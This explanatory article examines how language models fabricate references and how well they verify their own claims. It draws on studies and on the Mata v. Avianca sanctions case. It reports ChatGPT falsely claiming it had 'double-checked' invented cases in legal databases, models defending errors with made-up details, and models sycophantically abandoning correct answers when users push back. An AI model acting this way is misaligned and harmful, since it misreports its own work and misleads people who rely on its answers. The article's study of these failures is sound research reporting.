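# Language models verifying their own references and claims

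## What must be checked in a reference or a claim?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to draft literature reviews and answer medical or legal questions, and the answers often include references. Some of those references are to works that do not exist. Researchers call these fabricated references or hallucinated citations. Peer reviewers have missed some of them, and *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit that found them in 53 papers accepted at one machine-learning conference. Tracing every reference by hand is slow, so many users ask the model whether its answer is right, and developers have built more elaborate routines in which a model, or software around it, tests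 what a model wrote.

A reference has a fixed format: authors, year, title, journal or conference, page numbers, and often a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page for the work. A model with no search tool writes a reference as it writes any other text, one piece at a time, with each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. The most likely continuation is the real title if thousands of bibliographies list the paper, but for an obscure paper it may be an invented title that sounds plausible. The model produces both references in the same way, and they look alike.

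In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", another "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and the third "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three titles are plausible for a computer scientist with his interests, but none is correct. They attribute such errors to fitting a model to the overall distribution of language, rather than to word-by-word generation itself, since people also speak one word at a time.

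Fabricated references are hard to spot by eye. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two early versions of ChatGPT write 84 short papers in April 2023, and then traced all 636 references. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. About 98% of the fabricated articles named a real journal, and the fabricated entries had the same kinds of formatting slips as the real ones. Prediction alone seems enough to explain why some references were real, because a model can reproduce a string exactly if it appeared often enough in training. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) points to earlier work in which generated references were more accurate for works that other papers had cited more often. Walters and Wilder doubted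 that prediction was enough, because then one might expect every reference to be wrong, and they guessed that ChatGPT might recognise bibliographic strings and copy them.

### Existence, record and support

Before relying on a reference, a reader needs to check separately whether the work exists, whether its record (authors, title, venue, year and identifier) is correct, and whether the work supports the claim that cites it.

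In a made-up example, a chatbot writes that nurses make twice as many medication errors on their third night shift in a row. It cites "Halvorsen and Pike (2018), Consecutive night shifts and medication errors in hospital nurses", with the name of a real nursing journal and a DOI.

The first thing to check is whether the reference exists, and a working DOI is poor evidence that it does. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) checked 176 references that GPT-4o wrote in June 2025 and judged 35 of them fabrications. Of the 33 DOIs attached to those, 21 worked and led to real articles on unrelated subjects. To decide whether a reference existed, the researchers searched Google Scholar, then searched for the full author list, then for the full title. They repeated the process in other databases, and finally went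 through the journal's volume and issue and searched the publisher's site. If none of these searches finds Halvorsen and Pike's article, it is a fabrication, so there is no record to correct the reference against and no article to read for support.

Suppose instead that the search finds an article with that title by those two authors, published in 2016 in a different journal. Under Walters and Wilder's rule, the work would count as real because the title and authors match or nearly match, and the wrong year and journal would count as errors in the record. Such errors are common. Linardon and colleagues found at least one in 64 of the 141 real references in their study, most often in the DOI. Errors also occur when models can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three search-enabled models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for a complete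 bibliography entry. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Some entries had a single wrong field. In others, the author, title and venue were all wrong, which suggests that the model had substituted a different paper.

The article compares how tired nurses felt on the first and third night, and it never counts medication errors. Even with every detail corrected, the reference would not support the claim.

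The three questions have a natural order, and some checking software follows it. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for screening manuscripts, first compares each reference with three scholarly databases, then fetches the full text and confirms from the first page that it is the right paper. It compares the claim with the text only after these checks.

It can be hard to tell whether a faulty reference describes a real paper incorrectly or a paper that does not exist. Kim and colleagues give the example of a near-miss title, "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need", with every other field correct. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) grades references as "exact", as a "minor" hallucination if the intended work exists but some fields are wrong, or as a "major" one if no sufficiently similar work turns up. Two other papers use a single category of hallucination but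 define it differently. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains verifiably fabricated details, so a missing author or venue does not qualify. *CiteAudit* (2026) uses a broader definition, counting a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential fields. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) classes cases that automatic lookup cannot settle as "potential" and leaves them for a person to decide.

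A paper can have more than one correct record, because it may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, each with its own year and venue. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 44.8% of the quantum-computing papers in their initial sample had both a preprint and a published version, and they accepted either. The choice of what to count as an error affects results. When Kim and colleagues re-scored their tests without counting real but misdescribed works as hallucinations, a different checking tool ranked first. Fabrication rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies counted the same things as fabrications.

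For models that can search, citing papers that don't support the claim has become a larger problem than citing papers that don't exist. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave models access to biomedical databases and audited the 4,863 citations in their answers. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. Of those that did, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim, according to another language model. A second judge from a different model family put the figure at 10.6%, and no medical expert has yet confirmed either figure. In one case, a model reported vaccine efficacy of about 91% and cited an eye study that did not mention vaccines. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial in its text.

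Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a wider gap on general research questions. For the frontier models among the 14 they tested, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the scoring. Their software assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the judge, again a language model, failed any claim that the page left uncertain.

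Strictness matters a great deal because support comes in degrees. A source may be off topic, cover the topic without addressing the claim, contradict the claim, or support only a weaker version of it. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) grades the last case as a minor error and the others as major. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran checkers of different strictness on the same outputs and got rates of unsupported citation from about 3% to about 18%. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations were sound but disagreed on which to flag.

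Human authors also misreport their sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% misreport their source in some way, 8.0% seriously, with no improvement since the 1980s. The 8.0% is a closer comparison to Jeong's 15.9% than the 16.9% is, because the 16.9% includes small slips, such as "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

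### Claims without a reference

Many statements in a chatbot's answer have no reference, and checking them is different from checking a reference. A reference names one object, which publishers want people to find. Rao and Callison-Burch note that each field of a bibliography entry has a definite correct value in a publisher's database, whereas the truth of free text is often ambiguous. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) chose references as their test case for this reason in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*. They searched Bing for each generated title in quotation marks and called the title hallucinated if the search returned nothing. Four computer scientists checked a sample of 100 titles by hand, and each agreed with this crude rule on at least 99.

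A search like this cannot settle whether night shifts double medication errors. Finding that sentence on the web proves only that someone wrote it. The answer depends on which nurses and which errors a source covers and how it counts the errors, so two careful sources may disagree.

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish between grounded statements, which have a basis in the training data, and correct statements, which are true. The belief that people use only 10% of their brains is grounded, because many texts repeat it, but it is false. For titles, the two properties nearly always go together, because a title that appears in many bibliographies almost always belongs to a real work. Factual claims are more often grounded but false, so a check that relies only on the model's training may well pass a popular error. A method that works on references may therefore not work on claims.

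A claim with a reference can also pass one test and fail the other. Jeong's vaccine figure was about right, but its citation was wrong. A citation can also support a false claim if the cited paper is mistaken.

### Four kinds of check

An unaided check uses only what the model learned in training, while in a tool-aided check the model, or software around it, consults a database, a search engine or a document.

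Checks also differ in whether the model can see the answer being tested. When a user types "Are you sure that paper exists?" below a chatbot's reply, the model continues a text that already contains the reference. Agrawal and colleagues instead asked about each title in independent sessions, without the conversation that had produced it, and had the model answer without outside sources.

| | First answer in view | First answer out of view |
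|---|---|---|
| **Unaided** | The user asks in the same conversation whether the answer is right | A new session holds only the title and a question such as "Who wrote this paper?" |
| **Tool-aided** | A chatbot with web search goes back over its own answer and looks up the references | Software takes out each reference and compares it with database records |

Khajavi and colleagues' system belongs in the bottom right cell. It takes a single reference, looks for the closest real publication, and has a language model compare the two records rather than judge the reference from memory.

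The "tool-aided" label describes what a model could consult, but the model may have consulted less. All three models in Rao and Callison-Burch's test had search switched on, yet their accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower on very recent papers than on famous ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still relied heavily on memory. The choice of cell also limits which questions a check can answer. An unaided check of whether a paper supports a claim would have to rely on what the model remembers of the paper, which may be almost nothing if the paper is little read.

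### How to score a check

Four numbers describe how well a check finds fabricated references. Suppose a bibliography has 100 references, 10 of them fabricated, and a check flags 8 of the fabricated references and 9 of the 90 real ones.

- The base rate is the share of fabrications among all the references: 10 in 100, or 10%.
- The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of fabrications that the check flags: 8 in 10, or 80%.
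- The false-positive rate is the share of real references that it wrongly flags: 9 in 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged references that are in fact fabrications: 8 in 17, or about 47%.

So a check that catches four fabrications in five, and wrongly accuses one real reference in ten, is still wrong more often than right when it raises a flag. A detection rate quoted alone means very little, since a check that flags everything scores 100%. (Papers on factual claims often use "precision" for the share of a model's statements that are true, which is a different quantity.)

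Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the check. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If the base rate falls to 2% and the check stays the same, 1,000 references will include 20 fabrications, of which the check flags 16, and 980 real references, of which it flags 98. Only 16 of the 114 flagged references are fabricated, so precision drops to 14%.

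Kim and colleagues regard 2% as a realistic share of bad entries in the reference lists of papers submitted to a conference. The language models they tested without tools wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of good entries. At the 2% base rate, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision of the tools not developed alongside their benchmark. It caught only 48% of the bad entries but wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones, so about one in six of its flags would be right. Somebody has to look into the other five, and Kim and colleagues point out that each of them is an accusation against a named author.

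## What happens when a chatbot is asked whether its own answer is right?

The easiest check is to type "Is that real?" below the chatbot's reply. This is a same-conversation check, an unaided check with the first answer still in view. A New York lawyer tried it in 2023, and his screenshots became part of a court record.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit for such claims under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. Steven Schwartz did the research. His firm did not subscribe to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the big commercial databases of court decisions, and the service it used gave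 him only limited access to federal cases. So he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes the prompts. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy paused the deadline for suing, and it responded with general statements about the treaty and bankruptcy law but named no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings in federal cases, and for more cases. Each time he asked as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT made them up. The lawyers later acknowledged that six of the decisions they had relied on did not exist.

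One of the six was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The volume and page number cited for it belong to a decision of a different court, and the docket number belongs to a different case. When the judge demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* excerpt begins with a claim over a man's death, switches to a different man's claim about losing his seat on an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion.

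In *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, the law firm Hinshaw lists three questions that Schwartz asked ChatGPT about these cases. He asked whether Varghese was a real case, and ChatGPT said it was. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT apologised for "the confusion earlier" and said that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He asked whether the other cases it had provided were fake, and it said they too were real and in reputable legal databases.

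Schwartz testified that by then he had found two of ChatGPT's cases on his firm's research service, and had looked for Varghese without finding it. His searches gave different results for different cases, while ChatGPT gave the same assurance about all of them. He dismissed the failed search on the grounds that the case might be unpublished or hard to get.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT's assurance misled Schwartz. His first affidavit suggested he had asked for it before relying on the cases. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer would be worthless. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his firm, and the colleague who had signed the papers. The case is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but much weaker evidence that a careful user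 would have believed it.

A South African judge got a similar result with a case she already knew was missing. In *Mavundla*, decided in January 2025, lawyers for a local mayor cited nine cases, and the court's researchers could find only two. According to Moonstone's *AI in legal research under scrutiny after fake case citations* (2025), Judge Elsje-Marié Bezuidenhout entered the citation of one of the missing cases, *Pieterse v The Public Protector*, into ChatGPT. It answered that the case existed and concerned the powers of the Public Protector. She asked whether the case dealt with the failure to join councillors to a lawsuit, the point the lawyers had cited it for, and ChatGPT answered yes.

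Nobody established that ChatGPT had invented *Pieterse*, and the trainee who drafted the court paper denied using ChatGPT. The judge also asked about the case in her own conversation, so ChatGPT was not checking its own earlier answer. But her exchange narrows the possible explanations, because it shows that ChatGPT could confirm a non-existent case without having written about it earlier in the conversation. Both replies could have come directly from the wording of her questions, since the case's title names the Public Protector and her follow-up supplied the legal point.

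### Why a chatbot confirms a fabrication

ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and had no way to do so, as the software developer Simon Willison (2023) points out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. He attributes the phrase to the model's training text, which probably contains many exchanges like it, since people who are asked whether they are sure often reply that they have double-checked. People who write this have usually looked something up, but the model can write it without doing so.

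The rest of the conversation makes a "yes" even more likely. By the time Schwartz asked his question, the text above it described Varghese as a real decision, with a court, a year and a holding. A reply that treats the case as real fits that text, and the model would need some fact from its training to contradict it and call the case invented. There may be no such fact, because no document lists all the cases that don't exist.

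Willison tried to reproduce part of the episode on 27 May 2023. He asked ChatGPT for a complete summary of the Varghese case, without including Schwartz's earlier conversation. Sometimes it wrote a realistic fake summary, and sometimes it replied that it could find no information about the case. These were a few informal attempts made months after Schwartz's research, and the model may have changed by then. Still, they suggest that the assurance Schwartz received was one of several replies ChatGPT could have produced.

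### Errors that a model rejects when asked separately

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured how far a model's earlier words can lead it into further errors. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and GPT-4, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? All the numbers lay between 1,000 and 20,000 and all were prime, so the right answer was always yes.
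- Did a certain US state ever have a senator who went to a certain college? The right answer was always no.
- Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one particular city to another? The right answer was always no.

The errors were easy to isolate because a model that gets one of these questions wrong has to back up its answer with a specific false detail, such as a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight that is not on the list.

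The questions were also too hard to answer in a single step. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, and working out whether a large number is prime or tracing a route through a dozen flights generally takes more. Yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 got about 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%.

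Every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. When asked for a senator who had represented New Hampshire and attended the University of Pennsylvania, it named John P. Hale. Zhang and colleagues then asked about each false claim on its own in a new session. This time GPT-4 answered that 13 does not divide 9,677 and that Hale had gone to Bowdoin. GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

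Once a model has written "No", the most likely continuation is a reason for "No", even one the model would reject if asked about it separately. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. An error in an answer therefore does not always mean the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and a model may check its claims better when the faulty answer is no longer in its context.

The two percentages are detection rates without a corresponding false-positive rate, because every claim behind them was false. Zhang and colleagues compared what a model wrote in its answer with what it wrote in a new session. They did not ask "Are you sure?" in the same conversation and count the replies, although they mention that GPT-4 occasionally admitted its initial mistake while still writing the answer. Checking whether a court decided a case called Varghese also differs from checking whether 13 divides 9,677, because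 a model can settle only the second question by working it out.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut error rates to at most 10% on the prime numbers and 30% on the flights. But when GPT-4 still went wrong, its answer contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 counted three flights out of a city when there were two, then invented a third to match its count. Reasoning first delays when the model settles on an answer, but a mistake in the reasoning can lead to further mistakes in the same way.

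### Doubt can make a model drop a right answer

Models often abandon a correct answer when a user questions it. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro. A simulated user asked a question with a fixed set of possible answers, then challenged the reply, and the model either confirmed its answer or changed it. If the outcome was unclear, the simulated user asked for a final answer. The questions came from seven existing tests, on subjects such as school science, logical fallacies and legal questions.

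Over 67,640 of these conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The challenges contained no new information about the question. At most they contained an opinion, and the wording mattered a lot:

| Challenge | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 |
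| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 |
| The user claims a linguistics PhD and disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher said the answer is wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 |

Laban and colleagues found that models changed their answers twice as often when the user added "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" They call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to match its answer to what the user seems to believe. Earlier researchers had traced it to training on human ratings, which may reward agreement, but Laban and colleagues point out that it also appears in models without that training.

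The models differed widely in how often they changed their answers. Claude 1.3 changed 62% and lost 35 points of accuracy, GPT-4 changed 13% and lost 6, and Google's PaLM-bison changed only 10%. An apology did not necessarily mean that a model was correcting itself. Llama2-7b apologised in 93% of its conversations but changed its answer in only 69%, and the ChatGPT reply about Varghese also opened with an apology and then repeated the error.

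All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so a change is some evidence that the original answer was wrong. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But its average accuracy before the challenge was 88.4%, so out of 1,000 answers it would change about 92 of the 884 right ones and about 35 of the 116 wrong ones. On these averages, more than seven in ten of its changes would abandon a correct answer. This is the base-rate problem again, since most of the answers were right to begin with.

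On the legal questions, about 95% of GPT-4's changes went from "no" to "yes", while almost all of Llama2-7b's went from "yes" to "no". This could be because each model's initial errors were mostly of one kind, or because each model tends to favour one label after a challenge, whatever the question. Laban and colleagues also tried to train this behaviour out of a small open model, Mistral-7b, using similar artificial conversations, which reduced the loss of accuracy by 60%.

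These two failures, keeping a wrong answer and giving up a right one, may share a cause. The model's reply depends on the whole conversation, including its own earlier answer and the tone of the user's question. Schwartz asked plain questions about cases that the conversation already treated as real. If he had written "I don't think Varghese exists, are you sure?", the model might have apologized and retracted the case, but it might equally have done so for a genuine one.

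### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023 several research groups were reporting that models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these gains depended on help that a real user could not provide. They followed the procedure of the earlier papers, in which the model answers a question, reviews its answer and reports any problems, and then answers again, for up to two rounds. In the earlier experiments, the software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and a request to try again implied that its last answer was wrong.

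Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests, one of school maths problems and one of multiple-choice questions about common sense.

| | First answer | After review, loop stops at a right answer | After two rounds of unaided review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
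| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Accuracy rose in every row with the help and fell in every row without it. On the common-sense questions, random guessing with the same help would have produced most of GPT-3.5's gain. Each question has five options. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it had not yet tried each time the software sent it back, it would have fixed half of its errors in two rounds. That would have raised its score from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it actually reached.

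Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the maths problems. Among the rest, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. They concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Without that ability, a model gains no new information about the problem from a second look, and being asked to find faults may push it towards changing its answer.

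Huang and colleagues raised two further objections to the earlier results. First, some self-correction procedures had put clearer instructions into the review than into the original question. On one writing task, giving the model the full instructions at the start produced a score of 81.8, and a round of self-correction then lowered it to 75.1. Second, reviews take extra computation, which could be used for fresh attempts at the question. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated a maths problem, nine responses gave 83.0% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine separate answers.

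Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, disputed the conclusion. They argued that self-correction works when the temperature is zero and the request is neutral. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word, and at zero the model always takes the most likely one. Phrases such as "find problems with your answer" are not neutral because they suggest that there are problems to find. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass is most likely in a field. It switches to a tropical forest when asked to find problems and improve the answer, but stays with the field when asked only to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one.

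Liu and colleagues are probably right that wording explains the worst of Huang and colleagues' results, in which GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review. When Liu and colleagues used a neutral request and zero temperature, the score went from 75.92% to 76.00%. Review no longer lowered the score, but the gain amounts to only one extra correct answer on a test of 1,221 questions, the size Huang and colleagues used.

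Liu and colleagues got their best result by asking GPT-3.5 to give its reasons before its verdict when it reviewed its answer. Accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.49%, which would be seven more correct answers. The order was hard to enforce, because the model tended to give its verdict first whatever the prompt asked for. When the original answer contained no reasoning and the review began with a verdict, accuracy fell from 75.35% to 74.77%. When the review began with reasons instead, accuracy rose to 75.92%, the same as the model's score without any review when the original question asked for reasoning. So part of what looks like self-correction may just be the benefit of reasoning, which a user could have had by asking for it in the original question.

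The two conditions also do not account for everything that Huang and colleagues found. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, and both still lost accuracy. One of their review requests met Liu and colleagues' condition of neutral wording: "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." With that request, GPT-4-Turbo ended half a percentage point below its starting accuracy on both tests, or one answer out of 200. Llama-2 fell from 64% to 24% on the common-sense questions after one round. Neutral wording seems to protect stronger models from losing much accuracy, but it did not protect Llama-2, the weaker of the two.

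The two papers' titles contradict each other more than their results do. Both found that an ordinary request to look for mistakes could make answers worse. Where Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 improved on the common-sense questions, the gain was so small that a user would be unlikely to notice it. The conditions that favoured improvement are also hard to meet in everyday use, because chat applications rarely let people set the temperature. "Is Varghese a real case" is a fairly neutral question, but it invites a verdict before any reasoning, about an answer that also gave no reasoning. This was the only arrangement in which Liu and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5 showed a loss.

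### What a "yes, it is real" is worth

The models in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and their error rates should not be taken as current. Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, which probably prevents some of the errors that Zhang and colleagues produced by getting models to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. Many chatbots can also search the web. If one does so when a user asks whether a case is real, it is no longer relying on the model alone, and the user should judge its answer by what the search found. None of the experiments asked about references. They used problems that a model could reason about or facts that it might have learned, and a model has less to reason from or recall when it checks an invented reference.

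When a chatbot is asked whether a reference it gave is real, a "yes" is evidence only to the extent that the chatbot gives that answer more often for real references than for fabricated ones. If one reference in ten is fabricated, and a chatbot confirms 95% of the real ones and 90% of the fabricated ones, a "yes" lowers the chance that a reference is fabricated from 10% to 9.5%. If the chatbot confirmed only 20% of the fabricated ones, a "yes" would lower that chance to about 2%. A user cannot tell from a single "yes" how often the chatbot confirms fabricated references.

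In the FlipFlop experiment, the answers that GPT-4 kept after being challenged were only slightly more likely to be right than its answers overall. Before the challenge, 11.6% of its answers were wrong. Among those it kept, about 9.3% were wrong. GPT-4 was one of the steadiest models in the experiment and could usually answer the questions, so results are unlikely to be better for weaker models or obscure references.

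Extra assurances in the same reply add very little. ChatGPT said that Varghese was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, but this was not independent evidence, because the same model produced it with the same conversation in view and without consulting any database. Pressing harder does not solve the problem, because a chatbot may retract a good reference when asked a hostile question. Asking in a fresh session removes the first answer from view, but *Pieterse* shows that a chatbot can still falsely confirm a bare citation.

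A chatbot's defence of a reference can still be useful if it includes something a person can look up. ChatGPT had given a volume and page number and a docket number for the Varghese case, and had said the case was in two databases. Avianca's lawyers could not find the case on Westlaw, and when they searched the court system's electronic records for the docket number, they found a different case.

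## Can a model recognise a reference it has invented?

A fresh session, which hides the earlier conversation, helps only if the model has learned something in training that separates real titles from invented ones. Agrawal and colleagues ran an early test of this on six models: OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They reasoned that a model that cites a paper should have some information about it, such as who wrote it, so questions about those details might expose a fabrication without any outside source.

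They drew 200 topics at random from the 543 in a standard classification of computer science and asked each model for the titles of five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They then labelled each title as real or invented using the Bing search rule, which had agreed closely with their four human checkers.

| Model | Invented titles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% |
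| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% |

Many of the invented titles looked like mixtures of real ones. For example, GPT-4 produced "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". One real paper has nearly the same title, but about grid computing, and another is called "Access Control in Cloud Computing".

### Asking whether a paper exists, and asking who wrote it

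Agrawal and colleagues then put questions about each title to the model that had produced it. A direct query asks whether the reference exists. They wrote three versions:

- a plain question about whether the reference exists;
- the same question with a statement that a language model or assistant had produced the reference;
- a question that also included other references for comparison.

They asked each version ten times and scored it by the share of replies containing "yes". This share roughly estimates how likely the model is to answer "yes", which a single reply cannot show.

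An indirect query asks who wrote the paper. The model answers in three separate sessions, so no answer can influence another. The same model then compares the lists of authors in pairs and estimates how much each pair overlaps, from 0 to 100%. The average is the title's score. A reply without a list of authors counts as no overlap. In the researchers' example, the model was asked whether a paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, and it answered "yes". Asked for its authors, it named Mark Braverman and three others in one session, and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another. The two lists share no names, so that pair scores 0.

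The idea came from advice to detectives to interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses who saw nothing can easily both say yes to "Was he holding a gun?", but they are unlikely to invent the same detailed description. Similarly, a model can answer "yes" ten times because of how the question is worded, but it has far more ways to get a list of authors wrong, so its invented lists are less likely to match.

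### How well the questions worked

Each method gives every title a score, and the user chooses a cut-off below which titles are flagged as invented. A higher cut-off catches more invented titles but also flags more real ones. Plotting this trade-off for every possible cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises the method's performance as the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

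For GPT-4, the plain direct question and the indirect query performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.887 and 0.878. The indirect query did better than all three direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result for every model. However, Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the methods were not effective on GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models, and Llama 2 7B did worst.

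A user cannot work out from an AUC how many titles a given cut-off would flag. Agrawal and colleagues printed the indirect scores of 120 randomly chosen titles (30 real and 30 invented from each of GPT-4 and ChatGPT), so we can count how many of them any cut-off would flag.

| | Flag only scores of 0 | Flag scores below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, invented titles flagged | 26 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-4, real titles flagged | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
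| ChatGPT, invented titles flagged | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| ChatGPT, real titles flagged | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

These 60 GPT-4 titles are a small sample, and their AUC of 0.92 makes the results look slightly better than they are. The labels are also imperfect, since one title labelled as invented, on intellectual property law, is word for word the same as a real title listed beside it.

GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles, so if these rates held, about 92% of the titles with a score of 0 would be fabrications. Removing them would cut the share of invented titles in the list to about 11%. In a bibliography where 2% of references are invented, only about one in five titles with a score of 0 would be a fabrication, so the method suits a raw list from a chatbot much better than a finished manuscript.

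The real titles that GPT-4 handled well were mostly textbooks and handbooks, such as "Database System Concepts" and "Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning". "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization" and "High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing", the two that scored 0, were much narrower. A model may be able to produce a real title but not recall its authors, and the indirect query then flags the title as invented. Agrawal and colleagues consider this less serious than passing a fabrication. That is reasonable for someone drawing up a reading list, but wrongly flagging a real reference is more serious when the reference is someone else's.

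### Real authors for an invented book

GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". In all three sessions, it named Frederick S. Hillier and Gerald J. Lieberman as the authors. The three lists matched, so the title got the highest possible score and passed as real.

Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the invented title begins with the same four words. Asking who wrote the invented book therefore produces the same two names each time, as asking about the real book would. The three sessions were separate, but they all drew on the same training, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

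Similarly, for another invented title, "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", two of the three sessions named John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. Among the 120 printed titles, one invented title from each model had a perfect score, and both closely resembled real books. One was ChatGPT's "Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries: Technological Challenges and Solutions", which adds a subtitle to the title of an existing work.

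So agreement on authors shows that the model strongly associates a title with certain names. This is usually because the work exists, but it can also be because a famous work has a similar title. Models often build invented titles out of real ones, so this weakness is likely to matter in practice. Direct queries also had trouble with plausible titles, especially those of surveys and book chapters.

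Agrawal and colleagues suggest also asking about the year or venue. This would introduce new errors, because a real paper can have more than one correct year and venue. It might not have caught the operations-research title either, since the model could take those details from the real textbook.

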